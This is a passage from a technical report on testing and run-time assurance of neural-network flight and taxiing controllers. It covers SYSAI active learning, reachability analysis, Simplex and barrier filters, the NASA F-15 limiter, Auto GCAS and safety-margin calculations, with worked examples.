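Active learning aims at a map instead of a rate or a single bad case. The map divides the starting conditions into those from which the controller stays within the limit and those from which it doesn't:

$$S_\theta = \{\,(x_0, w) : M(x_0, w) < \theta\,\}.$$

SYSAI, a NASA tool whose name stands for System Analysis using Statistical AI, builds this map in a loop:

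1. The program fits a statistical model to the runs done so far. The model predicts $M$ for starts that nobody has tried and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
2. It looks through candidate starts for the one whose result would teach it most.
3. The simulator runs that case and returns the true value of $M$.
4. The program updates its model and repeats.

The second step reduces the number of runs needed. A simple rule is to choose the candidate with the smallest value of $|m - \theta|/s$, where $m$ is the predicted largest deviation, $s$ is its uncertainty and $\theta$ is the limit. Suppose the limit is 40 feet. A start with a prediction of 39 ± 3 feet scores 0.33, and one with 20 ± 5 feet scores 4. The program runs the first, since the second is almost certainly safe. SYSAI uses a more elaborate measure that also concentrates on places near the boundary. The statistical model is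 a collection of decision trees that split the space into regions and fit a very simple model in each.

NASA researchers have used SYSAI in several studies of Autonomous Centerline Tracking, a prototype that steers an unmanned aircraft along a runway. A network takes images from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's offset from the centreline and its heading error. A simple controller with a fixed gain turns these estimates into steering commands, while another keeps the aircraft rolling slowly. The network is frozen, and the X-Plane flight simulator supplies the aircraft, the runway and the images.

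He, Schumann and Yu, in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), varied the aircraft's offset and heading at the start of the runway. They counted a run as a success if the aircraft never strayed further from the centreline than a threshold:

| Threshold | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| 30 feet (9 m) | Almost none |
| 40 feet (12 m) | About half |
| 50 feet (15 m) | All |

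At the 40-foot threshold, starts to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than starts to the right. He and colleagues suggest looking for the cause in the training data, camera placement and controller design. The safe starts lay inside a boundary around the ideal start, which is on the centreline and pointing straight down the runway. This boundary expanded as the threshold rose. SYSAI can approximate the boundary with a simple shape, such as an ellipse, that a monitor can check quickly.

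The precision of these percentages is unclear because the papers describe the number of runs only as small. "About half" would have a standard error of 11 percentage points with 20 random runs and 3.5 with 200. Runs that cluster near the boundary are not a random sample, so these standard errors would not apply to them. The starting offset also counts towards the largest deviation, so the success rate falls if the testers include starts further out. Most importantly, the success rate cannot justify the threshold, because a threshold raised until every run passes only describes what the controller does. Whether an aircraft may stray 50 feet depends on the width of the runway and on the hazard limit.

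SYSAI uses "safety envelope" to mean the set $S_\theta$ of safe starts, whereas the deviation envelope here is the band of width $\theta$ on either side of the centreline. $S_\theta$ resembles the recoverable set, but it is defined for the learning controller instead of the backup, so it does not show whether the backup could rescue the aircraft from the edge of the band.

The boundary moved a great deal when the researchers varied the conditions as well as the start. The designers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the success rate at the 40-foot threshold stayed relatively high until about 1 p.m., then dropped sharply because part of the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. Earlier in the morning, the images were too dark. He and Schumann used this finding to set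 a rule that the system may run only between 9 a.m. and 2:30 p.m. That limit looks generous, since their paper puts the start of the afternoon decline at 2 p.m.

Camera faults produced equally irregular maps. In the 2021 study, the aircraft always started from the same position while SYSAI varied the brightness and contrast of the images. Each run processed 1,500 images. In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left and ended up in the grass. In one, it had run out of fuel and never left the start, so testers have to check failed runs before treating them as evidence about the controller. The researchers also placed a black square, ten pixels wide, on the image to imitate dirt on the lens. In most positions it made little difference, but near the horizon or the front wheel it could sharply worsen the steering, which a rule based only on the size of the dirt would have missed.

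Active learning explores only the parameters that engineers choose. If the first studies had varied only offset and heading, nobody would have learned about the shadow. The statistical model also interpolates between runs, so it can miss a small pocket of failures inside a region that looks safe. Because the network's training images and the tests both came from X-Plane, the results don't show how well the network would perform with a real camera on a real runway.

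### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis tracks a set of states instead of a single run. Starting from a set $X_0$, it computes for each time step a set $X_{k+1}$ that contains every state the system could reach from $X_k$ under any permitted condition. If all these sets lie inside the envelope, no run that starts in $X_0$ can leave it during the period analysed. No amount of simulation can prove this, but the proof applies only to the mathematical model.

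The steering equation above makes a small example. Suppose the aircraft starts within 3 m of the centreline and the network's error never exceeds 1 m. If the aircraft is within $a_k$ metres at one step, then at the next it is within

$$a_{k+1} = 0.9\,a_k + 0.1.$$

The bound shrinks from 3 m to 2.8 m, then to 2.62 m, and approaches 1 m. This two-line calculation covers every starting point and every sequence of errors, including combinations that random runs would almost never produce.

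Real systems are harder because the exact sets soon take complicated shapes. The program replaces them with simpler, larger ones, and the excess accumulates. Suppose the network makes no errors but the program ignores the relationship between the offset $y_k$ and the correction $0.1\,y_k$. It subtracts the range $[-0.3, 0.3]$ from $[-3, 3]$ and gets $[-3.3, 3.3]$. The bound then grows by 10% per step and passes a runway edge 10 m away after 13 steps, while the aircraft itself is heading for the centreline. The program cannot certify the controller, even though the controller works correctly. Better methods track such relationships but take more computing time.

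Neural networks make the analysis harder. A common type of unit outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. When the set of possible inputs to a unit includes both negative and positive values, an exact analysis has to follow both cases. Fifty such units can produce $2^{50}$ combinations, or about a million billion. Approximations avoid this splitting but enlarge the sets again at every time step. The analysis therefore works best over short periods, for small networks with a few numerical inputs.

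A camera is a more basic obstacle. To analyse the taxiing system, the program would need an equation that gives every pixel for every position, time of day and patch of dirt, and nobody has one. The small example avoided the problem by assuming that the error never exceeds 1 m, but engineers don't know whether that is true. One workaround replaces the camera and the network with a table of how often the network mistakes one position for another on a representative set of images. The size of the analysis then no longer depends on the number of weights. But the result is a probability instead of a guarantee, and its accuracy depends on how representative the images are.

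Other formal methods have similar limits. Jacklin discusses barrier certificates, which bound the probability that a system starting from a given set will ever reach an unsafe region. They require engineers to write both the plant and the boundaries of the unsafe region as polynomials. Model checking, which explores every state of a system, requires engineers to convert continuous quantities such as position into a finite number of steps.

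Analysis has worked for narrower questions. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a network that estimates the amount of fuel in an aircraft's tanks from sensor readings. Engineers showed mathematically that its output could not vary wildly between the tested points. In general, if the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of input, and every possible input lies within a distance $d$ of a tested one, then every output is within $Ld$ of the output at the nearest tested point. Engineers can make $d$ small when there are only a handful of sensors, but an image has thousands of inputs, so the tested points are always far apart. The fuel network also doesn't steer anything, so its errors do not feed back into its own inputs.

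### What continuing learning adds

All these methods assume that the controller stays the same from one run to the next. When it keeps learning, $M$ also depends on its learning history. Jacklin and colleagues point out that adaptive software is still deterministic: the same inputs and starting values produce the same behaviour. But the starting values vary, because a pilot may switch the adaptation on in mid-flight or the system may restart. Networks also often have more parameters than the aircraft has degrees of freedom, so the learning can settle on many different sets of weights, some worse than others. Testers therefore have to show that the learning converges repeatably on an acceptable solution.

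It must also converge quickly. An adaptive controller that takes over a damaged aircraft has perhaps a few seconds to learn something useful. Most learning rules correct a parameter by a fraction $K$ of the latest error, and the choice of $K$ links speed to stability. In the simplest case, with one parameter and a measurement that contains random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the effect is easy to calculate:

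| Learning gain $K$ | Steps to cut the initial error to a tenth | Lasting noise in the parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.23σ |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.58σ |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00σ |
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.73σ |
| 1.9 | 22 | 4.36σ |
| Above 2 | Never | Grows without limit |

Raising the gain helps at first, but with a gain above 1 each correction overshoots, and above 2 the overshoots grow. A real controller has many parameters and no such table, so engineers find acceptable gains by trial and error in simulation, according to Jacklin. He considers this a poor basis for certification because it leaves the test plan with no values fixed in advance and a flight-test team cannot easily repeat it.

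Lyapunov's method, the usual way to prove stability, only partly helps. An engineer looks for a function $V$ of the state that works like stored energy, positive everywhere except at the desired state and never increasing. For a deviation that follows $\dot x = -ax$, $V = x^2$ works because $\dot V = -2ax^2$ is negative for any positive $a$. The proof is the same for every positive $a$, but the deviation halves in 0.07 seconds if $a = 10$ and in over 11 minutes if $a = 0.001$. Jacklin objects that such proofs guarantee that the system will settle eventually but not how soon. He also doubts that officials will put much trust in mathematics that only specialists can follow.

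Wilkinson and colleagues add two problems with testing itself. A learned parameter can take infinitely many values, even within a fixed range, so engineers cannot test them all. And since nobody can observe exactly what the system has learned, a tester may not know what the right output is. They conclude that testing is inadequate unless analysis guides it. They ask for a way to sort learned states into a manageable number of equivalent groups and a measure of how much of the learned state space the tests have covered, neither of which existed in 2016.

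Finally, test results stop being valid once the controller changes. Jacklin and colleagues note that under the rules for aircraft software, the fielded system must behave as it did in testing. If engineers retrain a network on the ground once a month, they can rerun the tests each time, since a campaign of 125 three-minute runs takes a little over six hours. If the controller changes every second, it is no longer the one being tested by the time the first run ends. Engineers could instead treat the learned parameters as further test conditions, but even 20 parameters at five values each give about 95 trillion combinations.

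Some of these problems are now easier to solve. An envelope removes much of the uncertainty about the right output, because a tester only needs to check whether the deviation stayed within the limit. It also supplies the measurable requirement that Jacklin found missing, and $\theta - M$ measures how close, in metres, a controller came to failing. Active learning has improved on the sparse grids he criticised, at least for frozen networks. For stability and speed, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend L1 adaptive control, a design method that filters the adaptive part of the command so that the controller can adapt as fast as its hardware allows without losing its guaranteed robustness. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the aircraft, and they want monitors to check such assumptions in flight.

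Testing still covers learned states poorly. SYSAI can update its statistical model as a system changes, but the taxiing studies used networks that had already been trained. He and Schumann write that their set-up could in principle include training, so that SYSAI would vary the data and the learning algorithm along with the starting position. They left this out because the runs would take too long. Even if training were included, engineers would test only a sample of the controllers it might produce, and a controller that had kept learning for a year in service could still differ from all of them.

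## Keeping the system inside the envelope in operation

Tests show how often a learning controller would leave its envelope, but in service run-time assurance has to stop it every time. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial with the same lead author as the Have Leash analysis, describes this protection as a function that takes the current state and the learning controller's proposed command and outputs the command that reaches the actuators. The function should keep the system safe and otherwise change the proposed command as little as possible.

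### One control cycle

The control computer repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the state, and the learning controller proposes a command $u_L$.
2. The monitor compares the deviation with the envelope. It can use the deviation measured now or predict the one that the command would produce.
3. Protection passes the command, alters it or replaces it.
4. The actuators carry out the result.

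The taxiing aircraft from the specification example shows the difference between measuring and predicting. Its envelope is the ellipse on which $h = 1 - (y/6)^2 - (v/2)^2$ is zero, where $y$ is the offset from the centreline in metres and $v$ is the outward drift in metres per second. The command $u$ is a sideways acceleration, positive outward, of at most 1 m/s² in either direction, and each cycle lasts 0.1 seconds. The aircraft is 3 m out and drifting at 1.6 m/s, so $h = 0.11$. The network wrongly outputs an outward acceleration of 0.5 m/s².

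After one cycle of this command, the aircraft would be 3.16 m out and drifting at 1.65 m/s, with $h = 0.04$. That is still inside the envelope, so a predictive monitor passes the command. If the network outputs the same command again, the monitor predicts $h = -0.03$ and rejects it. The backup controller brakes at 1 m/s² instead, and $h$ rises to 0.09. A monitor that only measured the current state would detect the problem one cycle later, when the aircraft was already outside the envelope, so that kind of monitor needs a buffer inside the edge.

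### The Simplex architecture

The defining feature of the Simplex architecture, which Rushby credits to the computer scientist Lui Sha, is that it replaces the whole command with the backup controller's. Like the Trusted Backup design, Simplex has a monitor, a backup controller and a switch. Designers have to verify these three parts thoroughly, but not the learning controller.

The switch needs a boundary from which the backup can always recover. One way to get it is to find a Lyapunov function $V$, the energy-like function from stability proofs, that falls whenever the backup is in control. Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which the backup acts like a spring and a damper. Let $x_1$ be the deviation and $x_2$ its rate of change, in units that make both limits equal to 1. The backup commands an acceleration of $-x_1 - x_2$, and the function is

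$$V = 1.2x_1^2 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 1.1x_2^2.$$

Differentiating $V$ and substituting the backup's command gives

$$\dot V = -0.2x_1^2 - 2x_2^2,$$

which is negative everywhere except at the desired state. The region $V \le 1$ is an ellipse that fits inside both limits. A system that starts in this ellipse under the backup can never leave it, because it would have to gain energy to do so. The monitor therefore switches to the backup when $V$ rises above $1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small buffer.

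This ellipse covers about 69% of the square that the two limits enclose. Some states outside it are also recoverable, so the switch will sometimes act when it doesn't have to. The proof also assumes that the actuators can deliver any acceleration the backup commands, which is up to 1.27 units in this ellipse.

Large regions of this kind are hard to compute for complicated systems. The alternative is to simulate the backup in every cycle. Starting from the state that the proposed command would produce, the computer predicts the backup's path and checks that it breaks no limit and ends in a small region known to be safe, such as at rest on the runway. Designers then only have to prove that this region is safe. This gives the on-board computer more work, and noise and model errors affect the prediction more the further ahead it goes. Hobbs and colleagues also note that a simulated path is a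 series of points, so in principle the system could break a limit between two of them.

### Control-barrier filters

A switch is abrupt. The taxiing aircraft went from accelerating outward at 0.5 m/s² to braking at 1 m/s² within a tenth of a second. A control-barrier filter looks for the smallest sufficient correction instead:

$$\min_u \lVert u - u_L \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

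As before, $h$ is positive inside the envelope and zero on its edge. The function $\alpha$ is zero when $h$ is zero and increases with $h$. The constraint lets $h$ fall quickly while the system is well inside the envelope, more slowly as it nears the edge, and not at all on the edge. If $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, then $h$ can decay towards zero no faster than exponentially.

For the taxiing aircraft, $\dot h = -v(y/18 + u/2)$. When the aircraft is drifting outward, the constraint becomes

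$$u \le \frac{2\gamma h}{v} - \frac{y}{9}.$$

At 3 m and 1.6 m/s, with the network again proposing +0.5 m/s², the result depends on $\gamma$:

| $\gamma$ (per second) | Largest permitted $u$ (m/s²) | Command after filtering (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 0.50, unchanged |

The smaller $\gamma$ is, the earlier and gentler the corrections are. In most mechanical systems $\dot h$ depends linearly on the command, so the calculation is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that a computer can solve quickly.

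A suitable $h$ is hard to find because, in every state inside the envelope, some available command must satisfy the constraint. For the aircraft on its ellipse, the constraint never requires braking harder than 0.67 m/s², which is less than the 1 m/s² available. On a wet surface that allows only 0.5 m/s², the constraint has no solution on parts of the edge more than 4.5 m from the centreline if the aircraft is drifting outward, so the filter has no safe command to issue. An $h$ based on position alone, such as $h = 8 - y$, fails because its derivative, $\dot h = -v$, doesn't contain the command. Extensions of the method handle such cases by using higher derivatives.

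### Predictive filters

A predictive filter passes a command only if a safe backup path exists afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, worked out a version for systems that follow

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are known matrices and $w_k$ is an unknown disturbance of limited size. In each cycle, the program plans $N$ steps ahead and chooses the first command to be as close as possible to $u_L$. The plan has to obey the model, stay within the limits and end in a set that is already known to be safe. A simple feedback controller would keep the real system within a "tube" around the plan despite the disturbances, so the program tightens the limits by the width of the tube.

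When the program finds no plan, the filter carries out the remaining steps of the program's last plan while the feedback controller corrects for disturbances. After the final step, the filter hands over to a controller that keeps the system in the final safe set. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that this sequence never breaks a limit if the assumptions hold.

Suppose the taxiing aircraft has such a filter, with the runway edge at 10 m as its only limit and, for simplicity, no disturbance. The aircraft is 7.8 m out and drifting at 2 m/s, far outside the ellipse, and the network proposes +0.5 m/s². After one cycle of that command, full braking would stop the aircraft at 10.10 m, so the filter changes the command to zero. The aircraft moves to 8 m, still drifting at 2 m/s, and can just stop at 10 m if it brakes fully from the next cycle onwards. The filter lets the network use the whole recoverable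 set but leaves no room for error at the edge of that set. If the brakes deliver 10% less than the model predicts, the aircraft stops 22 cm past the runway edge.

### What each design needs

| Design | What its designers need | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A verified backup controller, and either a region it can hold or a way to simulate it | The backup is weaker than predicted, or the switch comes too late |
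| Control-barrier filter | A function $h$ whose edge the available commands can always hold, and a model of how commands change it | The actuators cannot deliver the correction, or $h$ does not depend on the command |
| Predictive filter | A model for planning ahead, a bound on disturbances, a safe final set and enough computing time | A disturbance exceeds its bound, or the model is wrong |

All three also need an accurate measurement of the state. The filters interfere less with the learning controller and are easier on actuators and passengers, but Simplex is simpler to explain and check, and has a longer record in aviation. The first standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft, ASTM F3269, was built around Simplex in 2017, and Hobbs and colleagues report that a second version also allowed filters. Industry and regulators have worked on the standard together. In their paper *ASTM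 F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who include staff of Boeing, the FAA and the German Aerospace Center, explain the reasoning behind the second version.

### The Collins taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, applied the 2017 standard to a network that steers an aircraft on the ground by estimating the position of the centreline from camera images. Cofer (2020) explains in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that software assurance for aircraft has to show that a program does what its requirements specify and nothing else. The Collins team could not show this for the network, so they left it unchanged and built an architecture to contain any unexpected behaviour. They used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform, according to the research programme's website, the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal.

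Three monitors estimate the aircraft's deviation from the centreline without using the network:

- The satellite monitor adds up GPS velocity measurements and is the preferred source.
- The vision monitor finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection. It takes over if GPS is unavailable or less accurate, and it can also reset the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations, starting from the best estimate of the other two, and serves when neither of them is available.

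A selector picks the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands NORMAL, SLOW or HALT, depending on where the aircraft is and where it would stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, and helps determine when the aircraft can resume after slowing or halting. The team generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the code is correct.

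To test the architecture, the team deliberately used badly trained networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), the conference paper on the demonstration, concludes that the architecture can maintain safety despite defects in the network. Cofer presents individual runs but gives no intervention or failure rates, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism works but not how reliably.

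The choice of monitors is sensible because a shadow that causes errors in the network's output has no effect on GPS. Even if GPS is accurate enough to override the network, the aircraft may still need the network to steer, because checking that the aircraft is safely on the runway takes less accuracy than steering it well. GPS is also sometimes unavailable, but the network must then be checked against a second camera-based method or inertial estimates, whose errors grow with time.

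### NASA's F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System went much further by flying a modified F-15 with a network that kept learning in the air. The aircraft's conventional flight control system had four redundant channels, but the network ran on a single research processor. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) explains that using one processor simplified the hardware and software but left no second processor to catch a fault. The worst case the paper considers is a hardover, in which a wrong command drives a control surface rapidly to one side and holds it there.

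Engineers capped the size of the network's weights and added dead zones so that it did not learn from small errors. A safety monitor in the flight computers disconnected the network and returned control to the conventional system if the aircraft exceeded any of a set of limits. The pilot could set the monitor to a narrow or a wide range. The narrow range allowed between −1 g and 2.1 g of normal acceleration (the kind that presses the pilot into the seat) and up to 90 degrees of bank. The wide range allowed −2 g to 5 g and any bank angle. Both limited the angle of attack to between −4 and 12 degrees.

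This arrangement failed in simulation. With a nose-up hardover, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. With a roll hardover, lateral acceleration stayed below the monitor's limit, so the monitor never acted, although the engineers considered the aircraft's response unacceptable. The pilots also required that disconnecting the network never jolt the aircraft by more than 2 g vertically or 0.5 g sideways from steady flight.

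The engineers bounded the network's commands directly with what they called a floating limiter, which placed a window around each command. Inside the window, the command could change as fast as the actuators could move. The window followed the command slowly, so a command that kept going in one direction soon reached the edge. The limiter then held it there, stopped the network from learning and started a timer. If the command was still pressing against the edge after 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the system reverted to conventional control. With the limiter, normal acceleration in the same pitch hardover peaked at about 2.3 g.

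The limiter's window had to change size because an undamaged aircraft needs only tiny corrections from the network, while one with a jammed control surface needs large ones. The window started tight, widened during the first seconds after a failure and changed again once the aircraft had settled. In pitch, with one of the rear control surfaces jammed, it could move at least 50 times as fast after the failure as before it. Larson and colleagues tuned these settings in a simulator, starting a hardover at every half-second of each test manoeuvre, or 40 runs for a 20-second manoeuvre. They cleared a condition for flight only if the predicted loads stayed within 80% of the airframe's design limit. In one run with a simulated failure of a canard (a small wing ahead of the main one), acceleration reached 11 g without the limiter and the load exceeded 200% of the design limit. With the limiter, acceleration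 peaked at about 2.5 g and the load stayed well below 80% of the design limit.

The flight results were mixed. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, report tests in which the flight computer locked the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced only half the expected pitching force and a strong unwanted roll. Two pilots flew in close formation and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. Both gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for precise tracking. With the stabilator locked, they gave these ratings:

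| Stabilator position relative to steady flight | Pilot A, network off | Pilot A, network on | Pilot B, network off | Pilot B, network on (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| −2° | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| −4° | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

The network generally improved the response in pitch, and in one case it reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But in two of Pilot B's flights it caused an oscillation in roll, which the pilot's corrections reinforced. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced this to one of the network's weights and calculated that a larger value of another weight would have stopped it. The network did not make that change because its dead zone discarded every roll error during the task, including those from the oscillation. The engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors they saw in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres. Another weight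 reached its cap, which may have limited the improvement in pitch.

The ratings come from only two pilots, and Pilot A's improvement from 5 to 3 without the network shows that practice also mattered, so they are weak evidence of how much adaptation helps a damaged aircraft. But there is strong evidence for the cause of the oscillation, which shows that a limit meant to keep learning safe can also prevent a useful correction. The evidence for protection against hardovers comes from simulation, although Larson and colleagues found that the simulator closely matched the aircraft's recorded motion.

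### Late switching

The F-15 reached 10.5 g because its monitor acted only after acceleration had crossed a limit, and by then the aircraft had the momentum to go well past it. Wong, Schierman and colleagues, in *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, found the same effect in jet engine simulations. After some faults, the monitor switched to the backup controller in time, but the engine still overshot its limits because the spinning fan and compressors took a while to respond.

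Designers can switch earlier, which requires the margin calculated in the next section. They can limit how fast a command builds up, as NASA did. Or they can predict the recovery and switch just before it becomes impossible, as the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does on F-16 fighters. Auto GCAS always recovers by rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. It continually predicts the path this recovery would take and starts it when that path, with a buffer, would meet the ground. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

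Switching early also has a drawback, because pilots dislike a system that takes over when they have the situation under control. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to decide that Auto GCAS should act no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues cite one pilot's view that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. A learning controller can't switch off its protection, so designers can intervene earlier than they would with a pilot, but doing so reduces performance and interrupts the controller more often.

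### Repeated switching

If the backup returns the system to its limits while the fault is still present, control can pass back and forth between the main controller and the backup indefinitely. Wong and colleagues produced this behaviour with a single faulty sensor. Their advanced engine controller used an on-board model to estimate quantities that no sensor can measure, such as thrust and stall margin (the distance from a breakdown of airflow in the compressor). The backup was a conventional controller that regulated a pressure ratio. When the fan-speed sensor read 500 rpm too low, the estimated stall margin fell below its 15% limit and the monitor switched to the backup. The estimate recovered, the monitor switched back, and about a second later the estimate fell below the limit again. The cycle continued for most of the run, and the fan speed oscillated with it. The true stall margin was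 sometimes still acceptable when the monitor switched to the backup, so some of the switches were unnecessary.

The system already had a rule to prevent repeated switching, which returned control to the advanced controller only after every limit had been satisfied for one second. The rule slowed the switching but did not stop it, because the fault lasted much longer than a second. It worked better to monitor the cause of the switching as well. The researchers compared the measured engine values with the model's estimates and kept the backup in control while any of them differed by more than 1%. The advanced controller then regained control only twice. The researchers also suggested capping the number of switches, after which the backup would stay in control permanently.

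Latching keeps the backup in control until a specified condition is met, and its strictest form is a permanent switch. Auto GCAS latches until the aircraft is on a path clear of the ground, while other systems wait for a person to reset them. Latching prevents oscillation, but one false alarm can mean losing the rest of the mission. Control-barrier filters instead avoid oscillation by making corrections that grow gradually near the edge of the envelope.

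Even one switch can jolt the system if the backup starts from out-of-date internal values. Many controllers add up past errors to remove a steady offset, and this sum becomes misleading if it builds up while another controller is running the system. Schierman, Neal and colleagues, in *Runtime Assurance Protection for Advanced Turbofan Engine Control*, therefore recommend running the backup continuously in "shadow mode" so that it can take over smoothly.

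### Backups that are hard to verify

Run-time assurance saves effort only if the monitor and the backup are easier to verify than the learning controller. Cofer raises this requirement as a potential problem for the whole approach. It is fairly easy to meet for a taxiing aircraft, since the backup only has to stop the aircraft. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a backup that could land it in bad weather might be as complicated as the controller it replaces.

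Designers usually respond by requiring less of the backup. Auto GCAS uses one fixed manoeuvre that engineers could check in advance and that pilots already knew from training. Other fixed-wing aircraft can fly a holding circle in clear airspace. Experimental aircraft often have a ready-made backup in their original certified controller, as the F-15 did.

Predictive protection is another way to avoid verifying the backup itself. The monitor checks every path the backup proposes and stores the last one that passed. If a new path fails the check, the system follows the stored one, so the backup could even be another neural network. Hobbs and colleagues count this as a formal guarantee, but engineers still have to show that the path checker and its model of the vehicle are right, and that the stored path leads to a place where the vehicle can safely remain.

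The problem grows when there are several backups. An aircraft may have one for avoiding the ground, another for avoiding traffic and a third for staying inside a geofence. If it is about to hit the ground and cross the geofence at the same time, the system has to choose which backup to use. One research system deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may let the aircraft cross the geofence while climbing. Keeping the backups separate makes each one easier to verify but leaves the hardest decisions to the component that selects between them. An integrated backup can find manoeuvres that satisfy several limits at once, but it costs much more to develop.

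### Faulty sensors and Qantas Flight 72

Protection that works as designed can still cause an accident if the measurements it relies on are wrong. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of the aircraft's three air data units began to send intermittent false values, or spikes, for all its measurements. Two minutes later, the flight control computers responded to spikes in the angle of attack by pitching the aircraft down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but FlightGlobal reports that it threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were hurt. A second, milder pitch-down followed almost three minutes later.

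An interim report by the ATSB established that the other two units were working correctly throughout, so the aircraft had enough good data to reject the bad. The computers also had a generally very effective algorithm for filtering out false readings. The final report, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, found that the algorithm could not handle several spikes from one unit 1.2 seconds apart. This was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340 in which the flaw had led to a pitch-down. Ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to find the flaw. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, Airbus redesigned the algorithm, but investigators never established what had set off the false data.

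Redundant sensors thus depend on the logic that combines them, so designers add further checks. Software can test whether each component is still sending a regular "heartbeat" signal and whether its values are physically reasonable, though the second test can miss a spike that stays within the reasonable range. The Collins design uses monitors based on different physical principles, so that one cause is less likely to mislead them all. Schierman and colleagues recommend a separate monitor for hardware faults, because a failed sensor can look just like an error in the advanced controller. Switching to the backup may then be the wrong response, particularly if the advanced controller copes better with failed hardware.

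When the checks find a fault, the designers have to decide what protection should do without reliable data. The requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third. The system must not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. This ordering makes sense with a pilot on board who can take over, although the loss of stall protection on Air France Flight 447 shows that the pilot may not cope. With a learning controller and no pilot, switching protection off would leave the least trusted component in sole control, so the backup needs a response that does not depend on the failed sensor. A taxiing aircraft can brake to a halt without knowing exactly where it is, but an aircraft in flight needs enough independent sensors to keep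 flying safely.

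## Setting tight limits for the first certification

At its first certification, a learning controller has test results but no service record. Its engineers know roughly how well the sensors, the monitor and the backup controller work, but not their worst-case performance. They therefore place the first envelope well inside the recoverable set. The margin between the envelope and the edge of that set must cover sensing error, reaction delay, model error and disturbance.

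### The parts of the margin

With perfect sensors, an instant reaction and full deceleration, the taxiing aircraft drifting outward at 2 m/s could recover from up to 8 m from the centreline, 2 m short of the runway edge. Less favourable numbers, again invented, bring the limit in a long way:

- The position measurement can be wrong by 0.5 m.
- The backup takes effect 0.5 seconds after the aircraft reaches the limit. During that time, the learning controller may accelerate the aircraft outward at 1 m/s², the most it can command.
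- The engineers can guarantee only 0.8 m/s² of deceleration instead of 1 m/s². The missing 0.2 m/s² covers both model error, such as steering that grips less well than the model predicts, and disturbance, such as a crosswind that pushes the aircraft outward.

During the delay the aircraft moves

$$2 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 \times 0.5^2 = 1.125 \text{ m},$$

and its drift rises to 2.5 m/s. Stopping then takes

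$$\frac{2.5^2}{2 \times 0.8} = 3.91 \text{ m}.$$

With the sensing error, the total is 5.53 m, so protection must act at 4.47 m instead of 8 m. The same calculation for other speeds gives these limits:

| Outward drift (m/s) | Furthest recoverable offset (m) | Limit with margin (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.22 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 7.47 | 2.03 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.47 | 3.53 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 0.22 | 5.28 |

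Just above 3 m/s, no offset is safe, not even the centreline. Without the margin, that speed was about 4.5 m/s.

At 2 m/s, the delay accounts for most of the 3.53 m. The aircraft travels 1.125 m during the delay and, at full deceleration, needs another 1.125 m to stop because it is drifting faster when the backup takes over. The weaker deceleration adds 0.78 m, though it would add only 0.5 m without the delay. The sensing error adds 0.5 m. Halving the delay moves the limit outward by 1.3 m, whereas halving the sensing error moves it by 0.25 m, so designers who want more room should start with the delay.

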